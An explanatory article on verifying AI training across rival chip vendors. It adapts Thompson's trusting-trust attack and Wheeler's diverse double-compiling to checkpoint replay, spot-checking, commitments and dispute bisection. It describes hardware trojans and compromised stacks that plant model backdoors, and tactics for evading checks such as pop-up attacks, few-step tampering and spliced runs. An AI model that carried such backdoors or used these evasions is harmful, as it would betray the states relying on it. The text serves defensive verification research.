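# Cross-checking AI training on chips from rival vendors and states

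## What could alter a training run beneath its code, and what remedy is being borrowed?

Cross-checking an AI training run means repeating part of it on another maker's hardware and comparing the results. It is meant to catch tampering that nobody can find by reading the training code, because the tampering is in the chips or the software that comes with them. The idea comes from a test for corrupted compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run.

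The proposal makes most sense when several states train one large model together and one of them could tamper with it. Suppose their engineers write the training code jointly, review every line and agree on the data. The run then occupies thousands of accelerators (chips built for neural-network arithmetic, such as NVIDIA or AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascend NPUs) for months. One state wants the finished model to do something the others never agreed to, such as writing slightly insecure software whenever a request comes from a particular government. It can't put that in the shared code, but it controls something beneath it, either through an insider at a supplier or because the supplier is its own national champion.

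Anyone who controls one layer of the hardware stack, the software and circuits that carry out the training code, can change the numbers a run produces without changing its source code. A compiler turns each line of the code into instructions for one type of accelerator. Those instructions mostly call a kernel library, a collection of fast routines for common operations such as multiplying matrices, which the chip's vendor usually writes. A driver passes the work from the host computer to the accelerator. Firmware, the low-level program on the device itself, starts and manages the chip, whose circuits do the arithmetic. Engineers call a hidden change in the chip itself a hardware trojan.

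Most organisations can ignore this danger because they have little choice but to trust their chip supplier, but rival states can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers situations where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against an outside verifier because a government has told them to. Several of the computer security experts interviewed for the paper said this is not the threat they usually plan for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to verify an agreement, which is to re-run some AI work in a data centre that all parties trust. Everyone would then need confidence that no company along the supply chain (the paper names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel) has planted a weakness in that data centre's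 chips. Open-source processor designs would be easier to trust, but they are far slower than current AI hardware, and according to the paper, building mutual confidence might take years of collaboration.

There is some evidence that such attacks are feasible, but it concerns finished models rather than training. *Evil from Within*, a 2023 paper, demonstrates a hardware trojan in a commercial machine-learning accelerator. The trojan stays dormant until someone programs it in the field, then replaces a few of the target model's parameters only when that model passes through the chip. Outside the chip, the model and software stay clean. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, researchers describe a compiler that plants a backdoor in the model it compiles. Corrupting a training run is presumably harder, because the change has to survive the rest of training, but the attacker also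 gains more, because the resulting model is compromised on any hardware.

### What a training step computes

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, and one such adjustment is a training step. The step begins with a batch, a small set of examples from the training data. In the forward pass the model computes its outputs for the batch, and a loss function turns the difference between those outputs and the right answers into a single number, the loss. Then comes the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally the optimizer, the rule for updating, moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

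new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move.

A model with a single weight can illustrate all of this. The model multiplies its input by the weight, which is currently 2, and the batch is one example with input 3 and correct answer 9. The forward pass gives 6. With squared error, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. At a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, and the model would now output 6.54, which is closer to 9. If a tampered chip returned −17 for the gradient, the same code would produce a weight of 2.17.

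Optimizers used in practice carry information from one step to the next. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute each update. Resuming a run therefore requires this optimizer state as well as the weights, and a checkpoint saves both at one point in training. Together with the data in the right order, the settings and any random seeds, the checkpoint determines what should happen next.

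A small piece of a huge training run can be recomputed if the model's weights are saved along the way. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide a run of T steps into T/k stretches of k steps each, and the customer downloads the weights after every stretch. Any stretch can then be rerun on another machine from the weights saved just before it (its checkpoint), without repeating the earlier training. Rerunning a recorded step from the same checkpoint, data and settings is called a replay.

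Even without tampering, two machines may disagree in the last digit of a result because of how computers store fractions. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent that says where the point goes. Nearly every operation rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it works from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101, and both answers follow the rules. Much of AI training uses formats about as coarse as this. The popular bfloat16 format, for example, keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. Chips also differ in how they add, so the same calculation can give different results. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic, reports one that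 comes out as 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and as 0.0020 on its A100.

### Thompson's compiler

People worried about malice hidden below the source code long before AI accelerators existed. The classic statement of this worry is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson. It describes a backdoor in the Unix login program that leaves no trace in the source code of either the login program or the compiler.

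The trick works because the C compiler is itself a C program, so each new version must be compiled by an older one. Thompson starts with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept the symbol \v for the vertical tab, character 11. At first they have to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can change the source to define \v simply as \v. This circular definition works because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. The number is no longer in the source, but it remains in the binary, the machine-code file, and each compiler binary passes it to the next.

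A deliberate attack can spread the same way. Thompson first added a few lines to the compiler that detect the source code of the login program and make the compiled program accept both the user's real password and one that Thompson knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice those lines, so he added more code that detects the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the output. He compiled this modified source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source. Anyone who then used that compiler to rebuild it from the clean source got a binary that still contained both additions.

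Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and he later recalled that the group noticed something odd. Wheeler cites this recollection in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* to correct the long-repeated story that nobody ever noticed. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself, and the group played with it until the self-copying part broke. Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found, and another attacker might not make the mistake that led them to it.

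Thompson said in the lecture that he could have targeted any program that handles other programs, not only a compiler, and even the microcode inside a processor. The lower the level, he said, the harder the tampering is to detect. Baker and colleagues see the same circularity in current hardware. In one common arrangement, a device's firmware reports on its own integrity, so malicious firmware could falsely report that it is intact. The researchers suggest that checkers may have to open the memory chip and scan it.

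### The second compiler

In 1998 a programmer named Henry Spencer posted a few sentences about a way to expose such a compiler. David A. Wheeler, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, worked the idea out, named it diverse double-compiling (DDC), and published it in 2005 as *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It needs a second compiler for the same language, from an unrelated origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and the second compiler T, for trusted. In the simplest case A's makers built it by having an earlier copy compile S, and the procedure goes like this:

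1. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. The result is another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If the two files are identical, A does what its source prescribes and contains nothing else.

Y can equal A even though an unrelated compiler, T, was used in making it, because T affects the code inside X but not the code X produces. Suppose S contains a rule that translates "double this number" as adding the number to itself, while T translates it as a shift of the binary digits. S also has to double numbers in some parts of its own program. Those parts contain additions in A but shifts in X, because T built X, so A and X are different files. But X is still a working version of the compiler that S describes, so it translates doubling as addition. When X compiles S, it writes additions in all those places, and Y matches A.

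Suppose A contains Thompson's traps. They are not in S, so nothing in S would cause T to put them into X, or X to put them into Y. Y therefore differs from A, and the difference shows where to look. A cannot interfere because it never runs during the two compilations.

Wheeler recommends first checking whether A reproduces itself when it compiles S. If it doesn't, something in the process is uncontrolled, perhaps an unrecorded setting, and a comparison with Y is hopeless. Passing this test is no evidence that A is free of traps, because Thompson's compiler is designed to reproduce itself, traps included.

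The method requires the compiler that S describes to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It also requires the same source, options and libraries that were used in the original build. T must be able to compile S and must interpret every construct in it as intended. T, the machine it runs on and the tool that does the comparing must all be free of the traps the test is meant to detect. T may still be slow, badly written, or even malicious in some unrelated way, as long as this doesn't change the outcome. To evade the test, an attacker has to plant the same traps in T, with the same effects, usually before knowing which compiler the defender will choose.

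A match also doesn't show whether S itself is benign. Somebody still has to read S, but DDC makes reading it worthwhile.

Wheeler's first demonstration used tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. The files did not match. After much investigation, he found two causes, neither malicious. First, tcc mishandled certain small numbers. Second, it stored a certain kind of zero in twelve bytes but filled in only ten, leaving whatever was already in memory in the last two. Once both were fixed, the files were identical.

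Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extends the method to compilers that were built with a different parent compiler. T first compiles the parent's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles the suspect's. Wheeler also gives a formal proof, checked by software, that under the stated assumptions a match means that source and binary correspond, and that a clean compiler will always match under normal conditions. He ran DDC on two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one with a Thompson-style trap. Only the clean one matched, and the differing lines in the other showed code that looked for a login program.

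Wheeler then tried GCC itself, with Intel's commercial compiler in the role of T. He settled on version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer versions. Again the results did not match at first. The build process wrote the name of a working directory into the binary, so both builds had to use the same directory. The more serious problem was that GCC's instructions for rebuilding itself from scratch skipped one library, which left pieces of the old compiler in the new one, contrary to what its documentation led users to expect. Once Wheeler forced a complete rebuild, the results matched bit for bit. The false alarms in these tests came from leftover bytes and directory names, and it took an expert a long time to find them.

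Others have used the method since. In *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Skrimstad (2018) built a Thompson-style attack on the compiler for Google's language Go and caught it with DDC. He also used more than two starting compilers, which makes it possible to identify the corrupt one, whereas a disagreement between two shows only that something is wrong. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building an entire operating system, got identical binaries from three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this as the first real-world application he knows of besides his own, but he considers the extra confidence limited because three versions of one compiler on three related systems are not very diverse.

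### From compilers to training

The proposal for AI training replaces the compilation in DDC with a training step. The trainer is the party whose machines run the training, and the checker is the party that recomputes some of it.

| Diverse double-compiling | Cross-checked training |
|---|---|
| Source code of the suspect compiler | Training code and data, with the settings and the starting checkpoint |
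| Suspect compiler | The trainer's hardware stack |
| Trusted second compiler | A hardware stack from another maker |
| Compiled binary | Updated weights |
| Comparison of binaries, bit for bit | Comparison of weights, bit for bit or within an allowed difference |

Baker and colleagues come close to this idea in a footnote on how a verifier might secure its own equipment. They suggest that the verifier could run the same computation on devices from several suppliers to detect backdoors that the suppliers had not coordinated, but they don't develop the idea or apply it to training in particular.

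Wheeler considered extending DDC to hardware, but his aim was to establish that a physical chip matches its design. That requires a way to decide whether two chips are equal, which might involve electron microscopes and would have to tolerate the small defects that every real chip has. It also requires the chip's true layout, which manufacturers often keep secret even from the chip's own designers. Cross-checking training avoids these requirements by examining only the numbers the chip produces. However, a match confirms only the steps that the checker recomputed, so a trojan that was inactive during those steps would go undetected.

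The table also has a gap, because training has no counterpart to DDC's second compilation, which removes T's peculiarities from the result. The rival's accelerator produces the updated weights directly, so its way of rounding affects the numbers that the checker compares. DDC does not assume that two different compilers will give the same output, though Wheeler complains on his website that readers keep thinking it does. A bit-exact cross-check of training, which demands agreement in every binary digit, does require the same output from two different hardware stacks, so Wheeler's proof does not simply carry over.

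The analogy holds up better on what to check. Wheeler describes a pop-up attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The later source is clean, but its binary is still malicious because the bad version compiled it. He advises running DDC on every release or, failing that, at unpredictable moments. Training has the same weakness. If a chip corrupts step 5,000, the corruption goes into the next checkpoint, and step 5,001 starts from there. A checker who recomputes step 5,001 from that checkpoint will find no error, because that step was computed correctly.

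Researchers have already built parts of this for other purposes. Jia and colleagues consider a customer who rents training from a cloud company and fears that the company will insert a backdoor. At random points in training, their method sends the same stretch to several cloud providers and measures how far apart the returned models are. In a test where half of the providers each inserted a backdoor of their own, it identified 99.6 per cent of those providers. The method assumes that the providers do not collude, much as DDC assumes an untainted T. But it is designed to catch the company operating the machines, and backdoors in the hardware and software stacks are outside the paper's scope. If all the providers bought their accelerators from one vendor, the method would reveal little about that vendor.

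*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has a trainer record how it rounded, so that an auditor can run the same training on a different type of GPU and get identical results. The three GPU types in its experiments all come from NVIDIA.

Staying with one maker would be simpler. A replay on the same model of chip, with the same software and a carefully controlled order of operations, has the best chance of matching the original run bit for bit. It would catch a trainer who used other data or reported weights that the run never produced, and it would expose a single defective or doctored chip among good ones. But it can't catch a trojan that sits in every chip of that type, or in the vendor's kernel library, and responds to the data. A certain pattern of numbers in a batch might trigger such a trojan. The replay uses the same batch, so it triggers the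 trojan again, and both runs produce the same wrong weights and match perfectly. Thompson's compiler passes Wheeler's preliminary test in the same way.

In the one-weight model, suppose the trojan turns a gradient of −18 into −17 whenever the input is 3. The trainer gets a new weight of 2.17. A checker using the same chips also gets 2.17, however many times it repeats the step. A chip from a maker not involved in the scheme would return 2.18, within rounding error.

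## How would a cross-check on a rival's chips be carried out?

A checker who has a rival maker's accelerators could use them in three ways. Full duplication means recomputing every training step, which takes about as much computing as the original run. Spot-checking means recomputing only some steps, chosen at random so that the trainer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. With dispute checking, nobody recomputes anything until someone objects to the finished model. The objector then repeats the training, and a short search finds the first step where the two runs differ.

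### Why every check restarts from a checkpoint

Training a model twice, once on each maker's chips, and comparing the finished weights works only if the two machines agree bit for bit, because small differences grow during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two finished models were almost as far apart as models trained independently from different starting weights (about 0.96 of that distance). When the researchers instead restarted every step from the recorded weights, the largest error was about 0.001 of that distance. Software settings meant to make GPUs repeatable reduced the whole-run figure only to 0.57, and they lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

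A small difference between two training runs can keep growing without a steady supply of new errors. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and continued training both with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably made the two diverge. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and unlike in textbook chaos, the distance between the networks didn't grow exponentially. Networks that had undergone long pre-training were far more stable than fresh ones, though more pre-training made some language models less stable again.

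If two chips round one early number differently, they can therefore finish with different models even when both run the training correctly. Tampering would also change the final model, so no one can tell from the final models alone whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

A checker who wants to duplicate a whole run has to reset the second machine to the trainer's recorded state at every checkpoint, so that rounding differences can grow only until the next one. Because all these states are on file, the checker can recompute the stretches between checkpoints in any order, or many at once, and doesn't need a machine as large as the trainer's.

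### From stolen models to treaties

Replaying training from checkpoints began as a way to settle who owns a model. In a scheme Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a fingerprint of the data. If someone steals the model, the owner shows this log to a verifier, who replays parts of it and accepts each result that matches the saved weights within a tolerance, the largest difference the verifier will attribute to honest causes. In every epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier replays the stretches where the weights moved most, because a forger's shortcuts should show up as large jumps. The researchers wanted the method to work even if the verifier had different hardware, but they treated the difference as something to allow for rather than a source of evidence.

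Other researchers soon found ways to forge logs that pass. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the idea to treaties, where forgery is harder to deter. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than honest training, but a government hiding a forbidden model might pay double. One proposed remedy is to make the trainer commit to the settings and the data before training starts, when nobody knows what weights the run will produce and so nobody can tailor a false history to fit them. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

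By 2025, reports on verifying AI treaties regularly included replay. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints to confirm that a declared run took place. They add that replay isn't enough alone, because a trainer could submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, and such code would replay perfectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses replay to account for a data centre's chip time. If the declared work checks out and takes up nearly all of that time, too little is left for a secret training run.

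All of these proposals are designed to catch a dishonest operator, and a checker could carry them out on the same make of chip as the original run. The closest proposal to a cross-check is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It calls for at least three checking systems with different hardware, software and supply chains, instead of trying to find one computer that rival states would both trust. The trainer trusts one system, the checker another and an outside party a third, and no verdict is released unless the systems agree.

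### A spot-check from start to finish

A spot-check depends on the trainer committing to its records, which it can do with a cryptographic hash function. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If the trainer hands over the hash of a record, the checker learns nothing useful about the contents, but the trainer can't alter them later without being found out. To cover millions of records, the trainer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and about 20 of its hashes are enough to prove that a record is one of a million that the final hash covers.

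Combining the pieces that researchers have proposed, a spot-check on a rival's chips would go roughly like this:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the code, the settings, the random seeds and the order of the data.
2. During training, the trainer commits to the state (weights and optimizer state) before and after every step.
3. With those commitments in hand, the checker draws some steps at random.
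4. For each drawn step, the trainer supplies the starting state and the batch, and the checker confirms that they match their hashes.
5. A machine with another maker's accelerators recomputes the step. It receives the starting state, the batch and the settings, but not the trainer's result.
6. A small separate device compares the two results.

A checkpoint can take up terabytes, so the trainer would probably save one only every so many steps. The checker would then replay all the steps between two checkpoints.

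The checker must choose which steps to check at random, after the trainer has committed to its results. A trainer who knew the choices beforehand could compute those steps honestly and tamper with the others, and one who hadn't committed could replace a doctored result once the checker asked for it. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer publish one hash for each epoch's checkpoints. They then use a number that doesn't exist when the trainer commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, to choose the steps. A checker who announces the choices epoch by epoch also shouldn't promise a fixed total, because a trainer who has counted them all knows that the rest of the run won't be checked.

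If only the chip vendor is dishonest, the trainer has been deceived and has every reason to cooperate. The check still uses commitments because the checker can't tell a deceived trainer from one colluding with the vendor.

The checks could also run during training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a sealed-off, trusted part of a processor secretly picks steps as they happen, recomputes them on the same batch and stops the training if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. This prevents thousands of later steps from building on a corrupted one. But the sealed-off part is much slower than the GPU it checks, so it can check steps only occasionally.

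Cankaya proposed withholding the trainer's result from the second machine. The worked example in Cankaya's draft is a model producing text, but the draft also lists training steps among the work to be replayed. It treats fast accelerators as untrusted because they are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. A compromised accelerator that had the expected answer could return it without doing the calculation, so withholding the answer means the accelerator can pass only by computing correctly. The comparison doesn't need to be fast, and a device that only compares bits can be simple enough for its owner to examine completely.

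The order in which the checker sends out steps also matters, because the state after step 5,000 is the same as the state before step 5,001. If the checker draws both steps and sends the later one first, the second machine already holds the answer to the earlier one. The checker can avoid this by sending the steps in ascending order or by wiping the machine between them.

If the two makers' chips can't produce bit-for-bit identical results, the comparing device needs the actual numbers, because hashes show only whether two states are identical, not how close they are. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the two results and divide it by how far the weights moved during that stretch of training. Without this division, an error that is trivial during rapid learning would count the same when the weights hardly changed.

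### Tying each step to the next

Every step in a record can pass its replay even if the record doesn't describe one continuous run. In the one-weight model, the first step moves the weight from 2 to 2.18. Suppose the record of the next step starts at 2.30 instead. With the same example as before, the gradient there is 2 × (6.9 − 9) × 3 = −12.6, and the step correctly ends at 2.426. Both steps pass their replays, but replaying either one alone would not show that the weight jumped by 0.12 between them.

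To prevent changes between training steps, the checker can require the committed state after each step to be identical to the committed state before the next. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, link steps this way and replay a random sample of them. Comparing two short hashes takes almost no compute, so the checker can compare them between every pair of consecutive steps and use sampling only for the replays, which take much more. The committed state has to include the optimizer state. Otherwise a trainer could leave the weights alone and change Adam's running averages, which influence later updates.

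Hashing every weight after every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma hash a compressed version of the weights. They prove that any change that leaves the compressed version intact must alter more than a few weights, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The method was designed to stop researchers from misreporting their training data, and its replays run alongside the training at the trainer's own site. A cross-check would have to move the replays to other hardware.

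A trainer can still cheat by making a jump, but the chain forces them to hide it inside a step. The trainer in the example would have to claim that a step led from 2.18 to 2.30, and anyone who replayed that step would get 2.33. The false claim is exposed only if someone replays that step. Baker and colleagues describe a trainer who joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. Only the few transitions between pieces are false, so random replays will probably miss them. The researchers instead recommend running tests that need little compute on every stretch, such as a search for abrupt changes in how far the weights move.

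### How many steps to check

If an attacker has tampered with a share p of the steps, one random draw misses the tampering with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a run has a million steps and the checker recomputes 3,000 of them. If the tampering affects 1,000 steps (0.1 per cent), the checker has about a 95 per cent chance of recomputing at least one affected step. If it affects ten steps, the chance is about 3 per cent, and if it affects only one, 0.3 per cent.

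Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed to rule out a given share of false results doesn't depend on how much computing there is to monitor, which makes spot-checking attractive for very large runs. But an attacker needs to alter a certain number of steps however long the run is, and in a longer run those steps are a smaller share of the total and so harder to catch. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching ten altered steps in a million, a checker would have to recompute about 259,000 different steps, more than a quarter of the run. To catch a single altered step, the checker would have to recompute 950,000, and recomputing the whole run would take hardly more work.

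The formula also assumes that recomputing a tampered step always exposes the tampering. If half of the altered steps stay within the tolerance, the 95 per cent in the example drops to 78 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues found that detection in their experiments roughly matched the formula, but they tested it on wholly fabricated stretches, which are about the easiest kind of tampering to detect, and on networks with at most 500,000 weights.

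Spot-checking therefore works well against an attack that needs many training steps, but poorly against one that needs only a few. A few might be enough near the end of a run, when little training remains that could undo the change. But an attack that uses fewer steps presumably has to change the weights more in each, and large changes are easy to notice. A checker could therefore replay the largest updates, as in the 2021 scheme, in addition to a random sample. An attacker who knew this could keep each update just below the size that triggers a replay, but would then have to spread the attack over more steps, which random checks are more likely to catch.

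The P needed depends on what the attacker stands to lose. Cankaya assumes the attacker is what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Such an adversary holds back when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as the backdoor is worth, any chance of detection above 10 per cent deters it. In the million-step example, 3,000 checks are enough to deter any attack that alters 36 steps or more, but an attack on ten steps would still be worth trying.

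Cankaya mentions two things that weaken the deterrent. Attackers can build a copy of the checking system and rehearse in secret until the attack works reliably. Also, a mismatch could come from sabotage, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the accused state can plausibly blame a malfunction, getting caught harms it much less.

### Checking only after a dispute

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes dispute checking, which it adapts from a method for settling disputes about computations on blockchains. A customer who is suspicious of a model asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare the single hash at the top, and the dispute ends if the two match.

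If the final hashes don't match, the parties look for the step where their runs diverged. They start by comparing hashes at the midpoint of the run. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and if they differ, a divergence occurred in the first half. The parties then compare hashes at the midpoint of that half, and keep halving the interval until they find a single step that both sides began from the same state and finished in different ones. Twenty halvings are enough for a million steps, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

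A judge with very little computing power can replay that one step and see who is right. If both sides hash the result of every operation in the step, the search can continue inside it. With 16,000 operations, 14 more rounds narrow the dispute to a single operation, perhaps one matrix multiplication, which an ordinary processor can compute. The trainer can't stall, because refusing to disclose a hash in time counts as failing the audit.

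The search can fail when the trainer and auditor use chips from different makers. If the chips round differently, the two sets of hashes differ almost from the start, and the search ends at the first harmless rounding difference, even if there is serious tampering later on. The paper avoids this by using the trainer's rounding records. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients from the different accelerators, allowing for the drift that honest training would produce.

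Dispute checking saves the judge time, but the objector still has to repeat the whole training run to produce a second record for comparison. This duplication happens only if somebody becomes suspicious. If a model writes insecure software only for one government, the other partners have no reason to object, and the targeted government may not notice for years. States worried about each other's chips would do better to check routinely. Bisection would still be useful after a failed spot-check. If the results are supposed to be bit-exact, ten rounds narrow a mismatch over 1,000 steps to a single step.

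### When the model makes its own training data

The training data discussed so far existed before the run began, but reinforcement learning produces some of its data during the run. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the attempts from each round become the training data for the next update.

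The trainer therefore can't commit to all the data in advance, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* offers no obvious way around this. Baker and colleagues lose a verifiably random data order, one of their main defences against forged records. They suggest instead checking that the trainer hasn't generated the data in a way that would make forgery easier.

The trainer can still fix the tasks, random seeds and scoring code beforehand, and commit to each batch of attempts after the model produces it and before the update. A checker can then recompute the update like any other training step. But a trojan could alter what the model writes, or the score it gets, without changing the arithmetic of the update. Replaying the update from the recorded attempts would then give a perfect match, so the checker also has to check a sample of the attempts.

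To check text that a language model has written, the checker feeds the recorded text into the model on a second machine and tests at each position whether the model would have picked the recorded token (a word or part of a word), given the same random numbers. Having the second machine write the text afresh won't work, because the model produces one token at a time. A tiny rounding difference can tip the choice between two tokens, and everything after that may be different. Comparing whole runs presents the same problem on a larger scale and has a similar solution. *DiFR* (2025) uses this replay method to check companies that sell access to language models, and it detects even subtle errors in how they have set a model up. The researchers had not tried it with speculative decoding, a way of speeding up generation in which a smaller model drafts the text.

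The trainer also has to record which version of the weights produced each attempt. Attempts used in one update may come from a model several updates old, and a checker who replayed them with the current weights would find mismatches everywhere. If the model used outside tools, such as a web search, the trainer has to record the results too, because the checker can't recompute them on any chip and the same search may return something else the next day.

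## Why do honest chips from different makers give different results?

Honest chips can disagree because they add numbers in different orders, and this can change more than the last digit of a sum. *Hawkeye* gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Then (a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1. To compute a + (b + c), the chip must first store −65,503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart. The chip rounds to −65,504, and the total is 0.

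A training step multiplies many large matrices, and each entry in a product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms. Two chips that group these terms differently will almost certainly get different results for some entries. They may also round differently. Software controls some of these differences, but others are fixed in the circuits.

### Differences in the circuits

Most of the arithmetic in training happens in the matrix unit, which multiplies pairs of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and adds the products to a running total, usually in a 32-bit format. Ordinary processors follow IEEE 754, a standard that fixes the exact result of every addition, but matrix units for AI mostly don't. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that following it would take expensive extra circuitry for every addition, which may not be worth it for neural networks that tolerate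 rounding errors. Nobody has standardised how these units should add, so each maker chooses its own method and publishes little about it.

Most of these units add a group of products and the running total in one step. They align all the numbers with the largest, cut off the rightmost digits that no longer fit, add what remains, and round the sum once rather than after every addition.

For 16-bit inputs, NVIDIA's A100 adds eight products at a time, and its successor, the H100, adds sixteen. This difference alone can change a result. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^−23, or about 1.00000012. Suppose the running total is 1 and there are sixteen products to add. One product in each group of eight is 2^−24, and the rest are zero. The H100 adds them all to the total at once and gets 1 + 2^−23. The A100 adds the first eight and gets 1 + 2^−24, which the format can't hold, so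 it cuts the total back to 1. The same happens with the second eight, so the A100 ends with 1.

The chips also differ in how many binary digits they keep while adding. If the largest number in the group is between 1 and 2, the A100 keeps 24 digits after the point and the H100 keeps 25, so a product of 2^−25 can affect the sum on the H100 but is dropped on the A100. With 8-bit inputs, the H100 normally keeps only 13, so anything smaller than about 0.0001 is lost when added to 1.

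The H100's adder for 8-bit inputs is coarse enough to harm training. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it significantly reduced the accuracy of a language model built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which then moved part of the adding to other circuits on the chip. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, keeps 25 digits for 8-bit inputs too. Software can also avoid the coarse adder on the H100 by using a second instruction that converts 8-bit inputs to 16 bits first.

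AMD and NVIDIA chips differ most clearly in how they round. Suppose the exact sum is 1 + 1.5 × 2^−23, which is halfway between two numbers that the 32-bit format can hold, 1 + 2^−23 and 1 + 2^−22. AMD's MI100 rounds to the nearest number and, in a tie, to the one whose last binary digit is 0, a rule called round-to-nearest-even. The two candidates are one and two steps of 2^−23 above 1, and two is even, so the MI100 should return 1 + 2^−22. It did when Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) ran this test in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. In Khattak and Mikaitis's model, NVIDIA's A100 keeps just enough digits to hold the sum exactly, then truncates it, dropping the digits that don't fit, and returns 1 + 2^−23.

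The true sum is about 1.00000018. AMD's unit returns about 1.00000024 and NVIDIA's about 1.00000012, so both are off by the same amount in opposite directions. No software setting makes either unit round like the other.

AMD's MI300 series rounds its final result to the nearest number, but earlier, when it lines up the running total with the products, it rounds down, towards minus infinity. Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sum 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001. Next to products of about four million, the smallest step the unit can represent is 0.25, so −0.000001 becomes −0.25. The large products then cancel, leaving −0.25. Units that truncate or round to the nearest number return 0. In a simulation with random matrices, the MI300's method produced errors that were biased towards negative values, while a version that truncated instead produced symmetric errors. AMD built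 a correction into the chip's 8-bit instructions but not into its 16-bit ones.

Chips also differ in how they handle very small and very large numbers. FP16 can hold numbers below 2^−14 (about 0.00006), called subnormal numbers, but the smaller they are, the fewer significant digits it keeps. AMD's MI100 and MI300 handle them, while the MI200 generation in between replaces them with zero. When Khattak and colleagues multiplied 2^−24, the smallest positive FP16 number, by 1 on MI200-generation chips, they got 0. Gradients are often subnormal, and the developers of PyTorch, a popular software framework for training, have warned that FP16 training may fail to converge on these chips. When computing gradients, their workaround converts the numbers to bfloat16, which covers a wider range but keeps fewer digits. The MI300 turns any product of 2^128 or more into infinity, whereas NVIDIA's units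 keep the product's value and can still reach a finite total if another product cancels it.

### Differences in the software

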